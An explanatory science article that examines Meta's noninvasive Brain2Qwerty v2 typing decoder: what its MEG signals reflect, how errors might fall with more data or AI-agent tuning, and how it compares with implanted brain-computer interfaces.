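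Fluent output also makes errors harder to notice. A carer who receives "cats ate npt aloqed" will ask again, but may act on a clear sentence that is wrong. Telling the language model what to expect could make this worse. SimpleB2T made far fewer errors when its instructions described a patient talking to hospital staff, but its remaining errors would then tend to look like ordinary patient requests. *Myovox* has less than half of version 2's word error rate, yet its developer judged it "not yet trustworthy unattended."

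*Brain-to-Language Decoding* argues that practical systems need feedback, correction and user control as well as accuracy. In the simplest form, the user approves or rejects each sentence. This requires a reliable way to answer yes or no, such as an eye movement, and the patience to reject a sentence when the next attempt may also be wrong.

A confidence score could reduce the number of sentences that need checking. SimpleB2T already uses a form of this, giving more weight to the brain evidence when its predictions from repeated recordings of a word agree. This reduced the word error rate from 49.3% to 36.6%. Version 2 has only one recording of each sentence, but it could compare Qwen3's sentence with the encoder's probabilities. If the encoder assigned very low probabilities to the letters of "stairs", the software could mark the word as doubtful or show the raw characters beside it.

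## Does it read thoughts or finger movements?

Several headlines in June and July 2026 presented Brain2Qwerty v2 as a kind of mind reading. Mirchandani's *Meta’s Brain2Qwerty v2 turns thoughts into text* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement, and Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* (2026) used almost the same words. Road to VR put "telepathy" in its headline. *Text Without Typing* opens by asking readers to imagine a device that "reads your intentions" in place of a keyboard, although every volunteer in the study typed on a keyboard.

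Meta's own wording was more careful. It described recording people "while actively typing" in its announcement, and Zhang and colleagues refer in their abstract to decoding the "production" of sentences. The volunteers heard a sentence, held it in memory and typed it, and the model received only the brain recording made while they typed. Telepathy would be a different task, because it would mean picking up something a person had in mind but did not act on.

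Still, the system could be using more than the brain signals that control the fingers. Someone typing a remembered sentence knows what it means and may be silently repeating the words. The scanner's sensors surround the whole head, so they could also pick up brain activity related to the meaning or the silent speech.

### Evidence for finger movements

The measurable brain activity comes mainly from the motor cortex, the strip across the top of the brain that controls movement, according to The Decoder's account of the version 2 paper. The article gives only this conclusion, so the best detailed evidence comes from version 1.

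Lévy and colleagues reasoned that if their network relied on the motor cortex, its mistakes should follow the layout of the keyboard. The network did confuse keys more often when they were closer together. The correlation had a strength of 0.73, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in how often the network confused keys (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

The keyboard layout also appeared in the network's internal representations. The researchers used a standard algorithm to sort the convolutional network's keystroke embeddings into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the left-hand and right-hand keys exactly, and sorting into ten groups also followed the keyboard layout. The network was trained only on labels such as G and H, with no information about which hand presses which key. G and H are neighbors in the alphabet but are typed with different hands.

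One volunteer typed BISION instead of VISION. This could be a spelling mistake, because B and V sound the same in Spanish, or a slip of the finger, because the two keys are next to each other. If a decoder confuses B with V, the cause is equally unclear. But few pairs of letters both sound alike and have neighboring keys, so similar sounds are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

Determiners such as LAS and LOS, which carry little meaning, were also easy to decode. Before the language model's corrections, their character error rate was 17%, compared with 38% for all correctly typed characters. Lévy and colleagues suggest that this is because determiners are short and common. Whatever the reason, a decoder that relied mainly on meaning should have made more errors on them.

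The timing is also consistent with finger movements. The signal that distinguished the two hands was clearest 40 milliseconds after the key press, and its pattern across the sensors was typical of movement. Dolan describes a 2019 EEG study led by Svetlana Pinet, who later worked on both versions of Brain2Qwerty. The study found that the motor regions for the left and right hands became active and were suppressed in sequence as people typed.

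Some of the signal may come from touch. By 40 milliseconds after a key press, the brain is receiving sensations from the finger. In version 1, the last 300 milliseconds of each 500-millisecond window came after the press, so the network received plenty of information about a movement that had already happened. The sensors probably didn't pick up hand muscle activity directly, because the keyboard was about 70 centimeters away from them.

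### Do typing errors reveal what someone meant to type?

The version 1 preprint also suggests that decoding involves "higher-level cognitive factors." Its evidence is an analysis of typing errors, which made up 3.9% of keystrokes. With the convolutional network alone, the decoding error rate was 52% for correctly typed characters and 71% for mistyped ones. Adding the transformer lowered these rates to 38% and 65%.

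This is weak evidence that the system decodes anything beyond movement. The researchers scored the output against the key the person should have pressed. A decoder that detected only finger movements would tend to output the key the person actually pressed, which this scoring counts as wrong. Gaps between keys also averaged 114 milliseconds around mistakes instead of 50, probably because the volunteers hesitated or noticed the error. In the paper's main text, the researchers conclude that decoding gets worse when people make a movement inaccurately, which is a narrower claim than the one in the abstract.

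But the convolutional network still gave the intended character for about 29% of mistyped keys, twice the 14% expected by chance. The brain signal may have contained a trace of the intended letter. Or the network may sometimes have misread the typed key as the intended one, since a slipping finger often lands on a neighboring key and the network often confuses neighboring keys.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by looking at cases where someone pressed M. If the network outputs N more often when the person meant to press N than when they meant M, the signal probably contains information about intention. The public MEG recordings should contain roughly 7,500 typing errors, so outsiders could try this.

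One sentence in the paper shows what happened to two slips at each stage:

| Stage | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | BENEFICIO | RIESGOS |
| Typed | BEMEFICIO | RIESFOS |
| Convolutional network alone | GEFEDISIO | RIESTII |
| With the transformer | GENEFICON | RIESGOO |
| With the language model | BENEFICIO | RIESGOS |

The convolutional network, which received only the half-second around each key press, recovered neither the intended N nor the intended G. The transformer, which could use the rest of the sentence and had learned some Spanish spelling from the training data, recovered both. This is only one example, but the corrections here seem to come from context.

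The same explanation probably applies when version 2 corrects misspellings. Its language model, Qwen3, can't reliably tell whether the volunteer mistyped a letter or the encoder misread it, and it can correct both in the same way. To show that the brain signal helps, Meta's team would have to find the intended letters in the encoder's output more often than the encoder's usual confusions and knowledge of spelling would predict.

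### Words in the brain before the fingers move

*From Thought to Action* (Zhang, Lévy and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the version 1 volunteers, provides better evidence that the brain recordings contain more than finger movements. It examined when the brain represents a sentence's context, words, syllables and letters.

The researchers represented the first three levels with embeddings. For the context level, they used the language model GPT-2, whose embedding of a word also reflects the words before it. They trained linear models to predict each embedding from the MEG sensors at a single moment, and tested them on sentences outside the training data. If the predictions correlated with the true embeddings, the brain signal contained some information about that level. For letters, the models predicted the letter itself.

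| Level | How long the signal contained information about it | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 3.0 seconds | correlation of 0.13 |
| Word | 2.8 seconds | correlation of 0.17 |
| Syllable | 1.4 seconds | correlation of 0.10 |
| Letter | 1.1 seconds | 8.1 percentage points above chance |

Before a person typed a word, information about the context appeared first. The models could then detect information about the word from 1.5 seconds before typing began, its first syllable from half a second before, and its first letter from 220 milliseconds before. After the word, information about the letters faded first and information about the context faded last. The signals for different letters also overlapped in time, so a single moment of MEG could contain information about up to five letters.

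These results show that MEG can detect more about a sentence than the current finger movement, but only a little more. A correlation of 0.17 means the predictions explain about 3% of the variation in the word embeddings, far too little to identify most words. Some of that 3% may reflect only a word's part of speech. Every sentence had a subject, a verb and an object, so a model could score above chance just by distinguishing nouns from determiners.

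The order of the levels is less certain than it looks. GPT-2's embeddings of neighboring words are similar because the words share most of their context. A model that detects the current word's context could therefore appear to detect the next word's, which would make context seem to arise earlier than it does. The volunteers had also just read the sentence, so some of the information about words may come from remembering it rather than from planning to type it.

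The companion study also leaves open whether its letter signals represent letters or movements toward particular keys. Testing people who can type on both QWERTY and the French AZERTY layout, where A and Q trade places, could help. When they typed A on AZERTY, a decoder trained on their QWERTY typing would produce Q if it relied on finger movements and A if it relied on the letter itself.

Even if the brain signal contains information about words, Brain2Qwerty may not use much of it. Version 1's windows began only 200 milliseconds before each key press, too late to capture most of the early activity. Version 2 could use more of the information because it receives the whole typing phase and its aligner is trained to match word embeddings.

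One way to find out would be to examine the words version 2 gets wrong. A system that used meaning should sometimes write "street" for "road." Version 2's worst published error turned a rule about cars into a fall down the stairs, which is not a swap between similar meanings. Version 1 once turned NUMEROS ("numbers") into HOMBROS ("shoulders"), an unrelated word with four of the same letters in the same positions. But version 1's language model used only spelling, so it could not favor words with similar meanings. A systematic count of version 2's errors would be much better evidence than these examples.

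In Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*, Alexander Huth, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin who did not take part in Meta's research, commented on version 1 and the companion study. He called the work "a real step in decoding, especially with noninvasive decoding," and said the team was getting as much from these signals as current technology allows. His praise is for the quality of the decoding and doesn't support the headline's claim about thoughts. The article itself says that the model's tendency to confuse neighboring keys suggests it uses motor signals.

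### Could it work on someone who refused?

The simplest way to resist a typing decoder is not to type, because the brain then produces none of the finger signals that Brain2Qwerty learned to decode. An unwilling person could also ruin the recording by moving their head or pressing random keys during training. If the person does type, an ordinary keyboard already records the text far more accurately.

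*Myovox*, the report on decoding speech from face muscles, says its system does not read thoughts, because the sensors have nothing to decode unless the face moves. Brain2Qwerty records signals at an earlier point, in the brain, so it is less certain whether it reads thoughts. Someone who imagined typing might produce a weak version of the usual signals. If version 2 produced a made-up sentence from a recording of someone doing nothing, others might mistake it for that person's thoughts.

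Whether people can refuse to be decoded is a more serious question for decoders that don't need movement. Huth helped lead the functional MRI study by Jerry Tang and colleagues that reconstructed the gist of stories people heard. He told Physics World that the team was "kind of shocked that this worked as well as it does." The decoder also recovered some of the gist when volunteers silently imagined telling a story, which is much closer to what the headlines about Brain2Qwerty describe.

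Tang's team tested whether the method needed the person's cooperation. When they decoded one person's brain activity with a model trained on other people, the results were barely better than chance. They also asked volunteers to resist while a story played, by counting in sevens, naming and imagining animals, or silently telling themselves a different story. The animal and storytelling tasks clearly reduced the decoder's accuracy.

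The first of these protections has since weakened. In 2025, Tang and Huth adapted a decoder trained on other people to a new person using little more than an hour of recordings, which could be made while the person watched silent films. The new person still had to lie still in the scanner and pay attention, but no longer had to listen to many hours of stories. The earlier tests therefore show how hard it was to use a particular decoder without cooperation, and later decoders may need less cooperation.

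Implants have come closer to decoding private speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz, Benyamin Abramovich Krasa and colleagues at Stanford University studied four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex. They asked participants either to try to speak or to imagine saying words without trying to move. Both tasks produced similar patterns of brain activity, but those for inner speech were weaker. A decoder turned imagined sentences into text with word error rates of 14 to 33% for a 50-word vocabulary and 26 to 54% for a 125,000-word vocabulary.

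The participants in these tests deliberately imagined words for the decoder. In another task, the researchers asked people to count colored shapes on a screen without telling them to use inner speech, and the decoder could still detect some of the numbers. A speech implant might therefore pick up words that its user never meant to share.

The Stanford team tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to communicate with inner speech, they tested a mental password. The decoder stayed locked until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang," which it recognized more than 98% of the time. Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the software, so they protect against accidental decoding more than deliberate misuse.

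The Stanford results also show that the motor cortex can produce a signal without actual movement. Paralyzed users would need Brain2Qwerty to work with attempted or imagined typing. But the Stanford implants recorded from inside the brain, and if attempted or imagined typing produces a weaker signal, it might be too faint to decode with MEG.

Research on imagined speech with MEG is at an early stage. Maghsoudi and colleagues used recordings of 13 people who listened to or imagined two poems, each 27 seconds long and repeated ten times. Decoding words from two familiar poems is much easier than decoding whatever a person is thinking.

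The evidence from MEG typing suggests that the system mainly decodes finger movements, possibly with a small contribution from the planning of words. It doesn't show that version 2 can recover a sentence someone is only thinking about. Meta's team could test this by asking the same volunteers to hear and remember a sentence, as before, but keep their hands still instead of typing it. If version 2's output matched the remembered sentence no better than it matched other sentences from the study, that would be good evidence that it needs the typing.

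## Would more recordings, or AI agents, bring the errors down further?

Version 2 kept improving as Meta's team trained it on more recordings. According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder got roughly half of the characters wrong with 20 hours of data and roughly a quarter wrong with all 90 hours. The error rate had not leveled off by 90 hours.

Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes the improvement as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data gives about the same gain. Going from 20 to 90 hours is slightly more than two doublings, so each doubling cut the encoder's error rate by about 11.5 percentage points. But each doubling requires twice as much new scanner time as the one before. The first took 20 more hours of recording, and the next would take another 90.

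### How far might the improvement go?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more data could "partially" bridge the gap with implants. In its announcement, Meta omits "partially" and suggests that the gap could narrow further "through data scaling alone." Neither estimates how many hours of recording this would take. One can make a rough estimate from the two published data points, but it depends almost entirely on which curve one draws through them.

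For h hours of recording, all three of these curves give a character error rate of 50% at 20 hours and 25% at 90:

- straight line in log hours: 50 − 16.6 × ln(h / 20)
- power law: 50 × (h / 20)^−0.46
- power law with a floor: 10 + 40 × (h / 20)^−0.65

With the straight line, each doubling removes the same number of percentage points. This can't continue past about 405 hours, where the error rate would reach zero. With the power law, each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, about 27%. The last curve assumes that some keystrokes leave too faint a trace outside the head for any amount of training to help. Its 10% floor is arbitrary and only illustrates the effect.

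| Total recording | Straight line in log hours | Power law | Power law with a 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 180 hours | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| 300 hours | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| 900 hours | impossible | 9% | 13% |
| Hours needed for 5% | 300 | about 3,000 | never |

These figures are illustrative rather than a forecast, and small changes in the starting points shift them a lot. For example, The Decoder reports the encoder's final error rate as 28%, not 25%. With that number, the straight line reaches 5% at about 430 hours and the simple power law at about 7,900 hours.

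Measurements between 20 and 90 hours would do little to show whether the straight line or the simple power law fits better, because the two never differ by more than about two points in that range. Doubling the data to 180 hours would show which of them fits better, but it would hardly distinguish the simple power law from the power law with a floor.

i-SCOOP reports a correlation of −0.93 between the amount of training data and the character error rate, again with no plateau. This result appears to come from version 1. If so, the steady improvement isn't peculiar to the new system, but the correlation doesn't reveal the shape of the curve. For ten evenly spaced amounts of data, a perfect straight line in log hours would give a correlation of −0.95 and the simple power law −0.89.

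At a character error rate of 5%, 10% to 24% of words could be wrong before the language model corrects them, assuming words of about five characters, counting the space. The share depends on how the errors are spread: the encoder's wrong words now contain two or three wrong characters each, but as errors become rarer, more of them will fall in separate words. The language model should then be able to repair most of the wrong words, since a single wrong letter in an otherwise clear sentence is easy to fix.

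Collecting 300 hours would take about 33 hours from each of the nine volunteers, or ten hours from each of 30 people. Collecting 3,000 hours would be a large but plausible project. The Japanese EEG dataset, made with simpler equipment, is already about a third that size. Meta has set up a $5 million fund to encourage open datasets, as part of its Digital Brain Project. Assuming an hour of MEG costs $500 to $1,000 including staff, 3,000 hours would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than finding people willing to spend so long in a scanner.

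### Whose recordings help?

The scaling result doesn't show whether it is better to record more people or the same people for longer. If the team drew the 20 hours evenly from all nine volunteers, each contributed a little over two hours. The curve would then show the effect of recording the same nine people for longer, but not the benefit of adding a tenth.

Training on other people's recordings as well seems to reduce errors. For the median volunteer, using pooled recordings instead of only their own cut the word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%. These figures probably describe the encoder without the final language model.

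That is a large gain. *Text Without Typing* notes that developers of brain-computer interfaces have often trained each model for a single user. Typing may suit pooling unusually well because everyone used the same keyboard, most touch typists use the same finger for a given key, and the brain's hand areas are in similar places from person to person. Pooling also helps with rare letters such as Z, since one volunteer typed only a few dozen of them.

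Some of the gain from pooling may come from more varied text rather than from similarities between brains. Unless everyone typed the same sentences, pooling also gave the encoder up to nine times as many different English sentences from which to learn common spellings. Meta's team could check this by comparing how much pooling helped with words in a volunteer's own training sentences and with words that only the others had typed. If it helped mostly with words that only the others had typed, the encoder was probably learning vocabulary.

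Pooled training also used nine times as many hours, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more people from that of more data. Researchers could separate the two by training one model on ten hours from one person and another on ten hours spread across all nine.

In research on heard speech, hours per person seem to matter more than total hours. Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues (2026) note in *LibriBrain100* that d'Ascoli and colleagues got by far their best results from a dataset with just three people, each recorded for ten hours, although other datasets had more hours in total. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) likewise credits part of the recent progress in functional MRI decoding to datasets with a lot of data from each participant.

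### Would a new user need ten hours in the scanner?

Ten hours of recording is a lot to ask of anyone, especially a patient. The typing implant in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration, which would take about seven minutes at the pace of Meta's experiment. Zhang and colleagues report no test in their abstract on anyone whose recordings were not in the training data, so the best evidence on new users comes from people listening to speech.

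The LibriBrain100 dataset was designed partly to address this question. One volunteer listened for about 80 hours, mostly to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks, and 32 others listened for about 40 minutes each. The decoder had to rank the right word among its top ten out of fifty, as in *The 2026 PNPL Competition*.

Adding the 80-hour volunteer's data to the training set raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the other 32 people, consistently across all of them. Adding the 32 people's data raised the 80-hour volunteer's accuracy on podcasts and specially written sentences, but slightly reduced it on Sherlock Holmes, for which that volunteer already had plenty of recordings.

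Mantegna and colleagues then reduced the training data for some of the 32. Twelve people kept all of theirs, ten kept half and ten kept a quarter, or about ten minutes. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only ten or twelve people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. But the result suggests that the decoder was learning most of what it needed from other people's recordings. The researchers consider this important because even 40 minutes may be too long for some patients.

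Pretraining is another way to reduce the amount of data each person must provide. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *MEG-XL*, first trained a network on about 300 hours of MEG from several existing datasets, without telling it what anyone was hearing or doing. They hid three-second blocks of the signal until 40% of a 2.5-minute recording was missing, and the network had to predict the hidden parts from the rest. This taught it what MEG recordings are generally like. The researchers then trained it to decode words, using either 13% or all of the labeled data in three datasets:

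| Dataset | MEG-XL, 13% of data | MEG-XL, all data | Best other pretrained model, 13% of data | Best other pretrained model, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people, under 2 hours each | 47% | 46% | 33% | 36% |
| Three people, 10 hours each | 55% | 61% | 26% | 62% |
| One person, 52 hours | 57% | 63% | 40% | 63% |

All the scores use the same top-ten measure, for which guessing gives 20%. MEG-XL's advantage was largest when labeled data was scarce, and it disappeared in the two datasets with many hours per person. Jayalath and Parker Jones report that MEG-XL could be as accurate with one hour of a person's data as a model without pretraining was with 50 hours. An earlier Oxford project, *The Brain's Bitter Lesson*, used a similar strategy with nearly 400 hours of MEG from 900 people, and its model also worked on people it had not been trained on. But its tasks were simpler than decoding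 words.

These results look encouraging for new users, but word timing may explain part of them. MEG-XL receives fifty overlapping three-second windows at once, so it could infer word lengths from the overlap. Jayalath and Parker Jones themselves exposed this shortcut in September 2026. The LibriBrain100 experiments also used MEG-XL.

The shortcut could also explain why so little data from each person was enough. A word in an audiobook lasts equally long for every listener, so a network that had learned from the 80-hour volunteer to use word lengths could do the same for anyone else with hardly any new recording. These experiments are well worth repeating with each window decoded separately.

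Accuracy for people with little data was also low. In *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, the organizers' pretrained decoder put the right word in its top ten 43% of the time for the 32 volunteers, compared with 73% for a conventional decoder on the 80-hour volunteer. The organizers trained the pretrained decoder without the 80-hour volunteer's data and expected adding it to help. They also asked entrants to decode recordings from eight people with no training data, the hardest test of whether a decoder can work for someone new.

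For typing, it would make sense to train an encoder on many people and then adapt it with a short recording from each new user. Version 2's gain from pooling, which the overlap shortcut can't explain, suggests that this approach would help. But the error rate after, say, 30 minutes of a new user's typing is unknown.

### Was it the data or the design?

Soon after the release, Tory Green, a co-founder of the computing company io.net, argued in an X post quoted by InfoQ that the advance over version 1 "came almost entirely from 10x more training data, not an architectural breakthrough." Green found this encouraging, reasoning that a shortage of data is easier to fix than a fundamentally hard problem.

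The scaling figures partly support this view. Version 1 learned from 21.5 hours of MEG and, without its language model, got 38% of correctly typed characters wrong. With a similar amount of data, version 2's encoder, which had a harder task, got about 50% wrong. Training on the larger dataset more than made up for the added difficulty.

But version 1 could not have decoded the new recordings without the keyboard's log, however much data it had. The new encoder does not need the log, which matters more for a practical device than a few points of accuracy. The last stage also improved through design alone, with the fine-tuned language model gaining four points over the n-gram model.

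The fairest test would be to train version 1's network on all 90 hours, with the keystroke times supplied, and compare it with version 2's encoder on the same sentences. If version 1's network did much better, finding the keystrokes would still be a major source of error, and a better design might remove some of that error. If the two did about equally well, version 2's encoder would already be coping with the missing keystroke times, and more or cleaner data would be the more promising way to reduce errors.

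Green's conclusion about the future is less certain than the point about the past. A system can improve steadily with up to 90 hours of data and still be approaching a limit set by the weak signal, as the power law with a floor illustrates.

Better design can also get more out of existing recordings. In *MEG2text*, a retrained MEG-XL never ranked some words in its top ten because competing words scored higher, even though the scores for those words were informative. The rule for choosing a word wasted this evidence from the brain, and fixing it needs no more scanning.

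### What did the AI agents contribute?

Meta's team also used AI agents to improve the design. These are language models that can edit code, run it and use the results to choose what to try next. The Decoder reports that the team set up three independent agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to lower the error rate.

The agents found several changes that helped with every participant. The Decoder names three:

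- **Label smoothing** makes a model less certain during training. Normally, training pushes the model to give the correct answer a probability of 100%. With label smoothing, the target might be 90%, with the rest spread over the other options. This discourages the model from memorizing its examples.
- **Modality dropout** randomly hides one of the language model's two inputs during training.
- **Shorter prompts** cut the instructions that the language model receives along with the brain-derived input. A fine-tuned model has already learned its task from thousands of examples, so long instructions add little and may distract it.

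None of these changes was new. Label smoothing and modality dropout were established techniques, and the agents found that they worked here. Shorter prompts and modality dropout apply to the last stage of the system, and label smoothing may too. If the agents mainly improved that stage, they didn't address the encoder, which seems to limit the final result more.

The agents beat a standard optimization method "by a clear margin," according to The Decoder. Such methods usually adjust only the settings that researchers have listed, such as how fast the model learns. They can't add modality dropout to a program that doesn't have it. The agents could rewrite the code, so their success doesn't show that they are better at tuning those settings.

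The changes helped every volunteer, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A useless change has about an even chance of appearing to help any one volunteer, so if the nine results were independent, it would have about a 1 in 512 chance of appearing to help all nine. But the results are not fully independent because the volunteers share a model, and agents can try hundreds of changes, so one or two useless ones could still appear to help everyone.

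The same agents failed when the team gave them an open-ended task. They made extensive changes to the code, and most of the computing jobs crashed. An agent can learn from each small change to a working program because the program nearly always still produces a score. When a large rewrite crashes, the agent has to fix the bug before it can find out whether the idea was any good. The team concluded that human research remains essential for now.

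In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues list AI agents, deep learning and the fine-tuned language model as the three main ways AI made version 2's performance possible. Meta's announcement describes a more modest role for the agents, in which they explored possible improvements while engineers chose the final training settings by hand.

The failure may have depended on how the team set the task as well as on the model. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, nine agents worked in parallel on the problem of using weak AI models to supervise stronger ones. The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction and measured progress with a single score. They said they were "excited to apply automation to ambitious alignment research today." A similar arrangement might work for brain decoding, where the error rate is an obvious score and one agent could work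 on the encoder while another worked on the aligner.

Models stronger than Opus 4.6 have also appeared since Meta's experiment. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked several of them to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. It found that they differed widely in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results, with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 far ahead of the rest. Agents like these would probably crash fewer jobs than Meta's did. But none of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the techniques that worked resembled published ones.

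Even much better agents would be limited by the available recordings. If each volunteer's validation set is about as small as their test set, which has an estimated 240 sentences, the agents can compare their ideas on only about 2,200 sentences in total. More recordings would give the encoder more examples and let the agents reliably detect smaller improvements.

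## How does it compare with surgically implanted devices?

The implant most like Brain2Qwerty v2 also decodes typing and comes from BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals that has tested brain implants in people with paralysis since 2004. Justin Jude and colleagues published the results in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2026. Two people took part, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury. Each looked at a QWERTY keyboard on a screen and attempted the finger movement assigned to each letter. Every letter corresponded to one finger and one position (up, down or curled).

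One participant with an implant typed up to 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Version 2's average word error rate is 39%, about 24 times as high. At an error rate of 1.6%, 89% of seven-word sentences would be perfect if errors were independent, while version 2 decoded 28% of its best volunteer's sentences perfectly.

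The other participant was slower, reaching 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster typist was the one with the spinal injury. Electrode placement may explain part of the difference. The dataset for *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* shows that both people had six arrays of 64 electrodes. In the participant known as T18, surgeons put all six in the hand area of the motor cortex, across both sides of the brain. In T17, they put two there and four in areas involved in speech, so T17's typing decoder had far fewer useful electrodes. T17 is almost certainly the person with ALS, who could no longer speak.

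The implant needs as few as 30 calibration sentences, but T18 copied about 1,600 over nine weeks, so the decoder that produced the best results may have learned from many more than 30. Meta's volunteers each typed about 2,400. The implant also needs recalibrating before each use, which Daniel Rubin, a neurologist and one of the researchers, compared to tuning a musical instrument every day.

The implant worked live, whereas Meta has not demonstrated live use of version 2. Participants with the implant could type whatever they wanted, and the software ended a sentence when it detected that they had stopped. They produced 120 sentences, 104 of them from participant T17. Afterward, the researchers confirmed with the participant what they had meant to type.

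The implant's task was somewhat easier because the typing was slower. At 110 characters a minute, attempted keystrokes are about 545 milliseconds apart. The volunteers in version 1 typed a key about every 150 milliseconds, so the brain signals for neighboring keys overlapped much more. The implant system used a 5-gram language model, the same simple type as in version 1, so a better language model can't explain its advantage. Most of the difference must come from the recordings.

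### Why do electrodes inside the brain give a cleaner signal?

The electrodes in the BrainGate implants are 1.5 millimeters long and sit among the nerve cells, while MEG sensors are centimeters away. The number of sensors is not the main reason for the difference in performance, since each BrainGate participant had 384 electrodes, not many more than the 306 channels of the MEG scanner used for version 1.

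At that distance, an electrode can detect spikes, the electrical pulses that individual nerve cells use to send signals. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. The typing implant took 30,000 readings a second and kept fluctuations between 250 and 5,000 cycles a second, where spikes are easiest to detect. For each ten-millisecond interval, the software counted how often the voltage crossed a threshold and measured the overall strength of the signal.

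MEG can't normally detect individual spikes, because their magnetic fields are tiny and too brief to add up reliably across many cells. For version 1, Meta's team also discarded signals above 20 cycles a second, so its method and implants rely on almost entirely different parts of the brain's activity.

Measuring thousands of cells together, as MEG does, also hides differences between them. Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second when a person moves the index finger and five times when they move the middle finger, while its neighbor does the reverse. An electrode beside either cell would record a different rate for each finger. A distant sensor that measured only the cells' combined activity would record 25 firings a second for either finger.

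Signals from real cells don't cancel completely, and different fingers activate partly different patches of cortex, so MEG loses only some of the difference. Still, this loss is one reason to doubt that more MEG recordings alone could lower version 2's error rate to 1.6%.

### From slow spelling to daily conversation

Early communication implants let users move a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, gives an average of about eight words a minute for one such system. In 2021, a BrainGate team instead asked a paralyzed man to imagine writing letters by hand. The system produced 90 characters a minute with 94% accuracy, and autocorrection raised the accuracy above 99%.

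Decoding attempted speech is faster, because people can say a word in less time than they can spell it. In 2023, a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, although 23.8% of the words were wrong. A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reached 78 words a minute that year. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, a Chinese article about Neuralink by 江流川 (2026), reports both results.

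The next major improvement came in 2024, when Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5% word accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Their participant, T15, is a man with ALS whose speech had become very hard to understand. In 2025, two other studies described implants that generate a synthetic voice while the person is still trying to speak.

T15 has since provided the best evidence that an implant can work in everyday life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. His earlier options allowed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, or 6.8 through people who had learned to understand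 his speech.

The implanted system has some of the same parts as version 2. A neural network converts signals from 256 electrodes into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of English, and language models then turn the sounds into words. The researchers trained the network with CTC, as Meta's team did with its encoder. Unlike the conformer in version 2, this network uses almost no signal from after the moment it is decoding, so words appear on the screen as T15 tries to say them, with an estimated delay of 160 to 240 milliseconds. After he finishes, the software rechecks the whole sentence, which typically takes another 1.8 seconds.

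The researchers measured accuracy by asking T15 to repeat sentences from a screen. When he tried to speak aloud, the system got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute. Mouthing the words silently was less tiring for him and faster, at about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%.

These tests resemble Meta's because the correct sentence is known. In conversation, only T15 knew what he meant to say, so he rated the results himself:

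| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct immediately | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect (the remainder) | 7.7% |

The 53.3% figure counts only sentences with every word correct, and his sentences averaged almost 11 words, so it is better than it may look. The result still shows that free conversation is harder to decode than a copying test, as Card and colleagues acknowledge. If version 2 also did worse with freely chosen sentences, its error rate in everyday use would be above 39%.

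When rating sentences, T15 generally called one "mostly correct" if at least about two-thirds of its words were right. With a 39% error rate, version 2 gets 61% of words right on average, slightly below that threshold. Because its errors cluster, many of its sentences would be above the threshold and many far below it.

MEG does much worse on tasks closer to what speech implants do. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a 2026 study by Vélez and colleagues that tried to recover the sounds of sentences people heard. With ten hours of MEG per person, the decoder got 62.2% of the sounds and 65.8% of the characters wrong. Hearing is a different task from attempted speech, but the result fits other MEG studies, where typing is easier to decode than speech.

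### What has Neuralink shown?

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has implanted its device in far more people than either BrainGate study described above. In November 2026, the company said it had worked with more than 30 participants, up from 21 in January. Silverman also reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial of the implant, which is still experimental. This type of study can support an application to sell a device.

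A surgeon places the N1 implant in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain. Like BrainGate's arrays, the threads record electrical activity close to nerve cells. The N1 sends its data wirelessly, so no cable has to pass through the skin.

Most of Neuralink's early demonstrations involved controlling a cursor. Cursor control is usually measured in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one participant exceeded ten bits per second within a week, while able-bodied people usually manage eight to ten with a mouse. T15 achieved 2.9 bits per second with electrodes in the speech area, but the tests may have differed.

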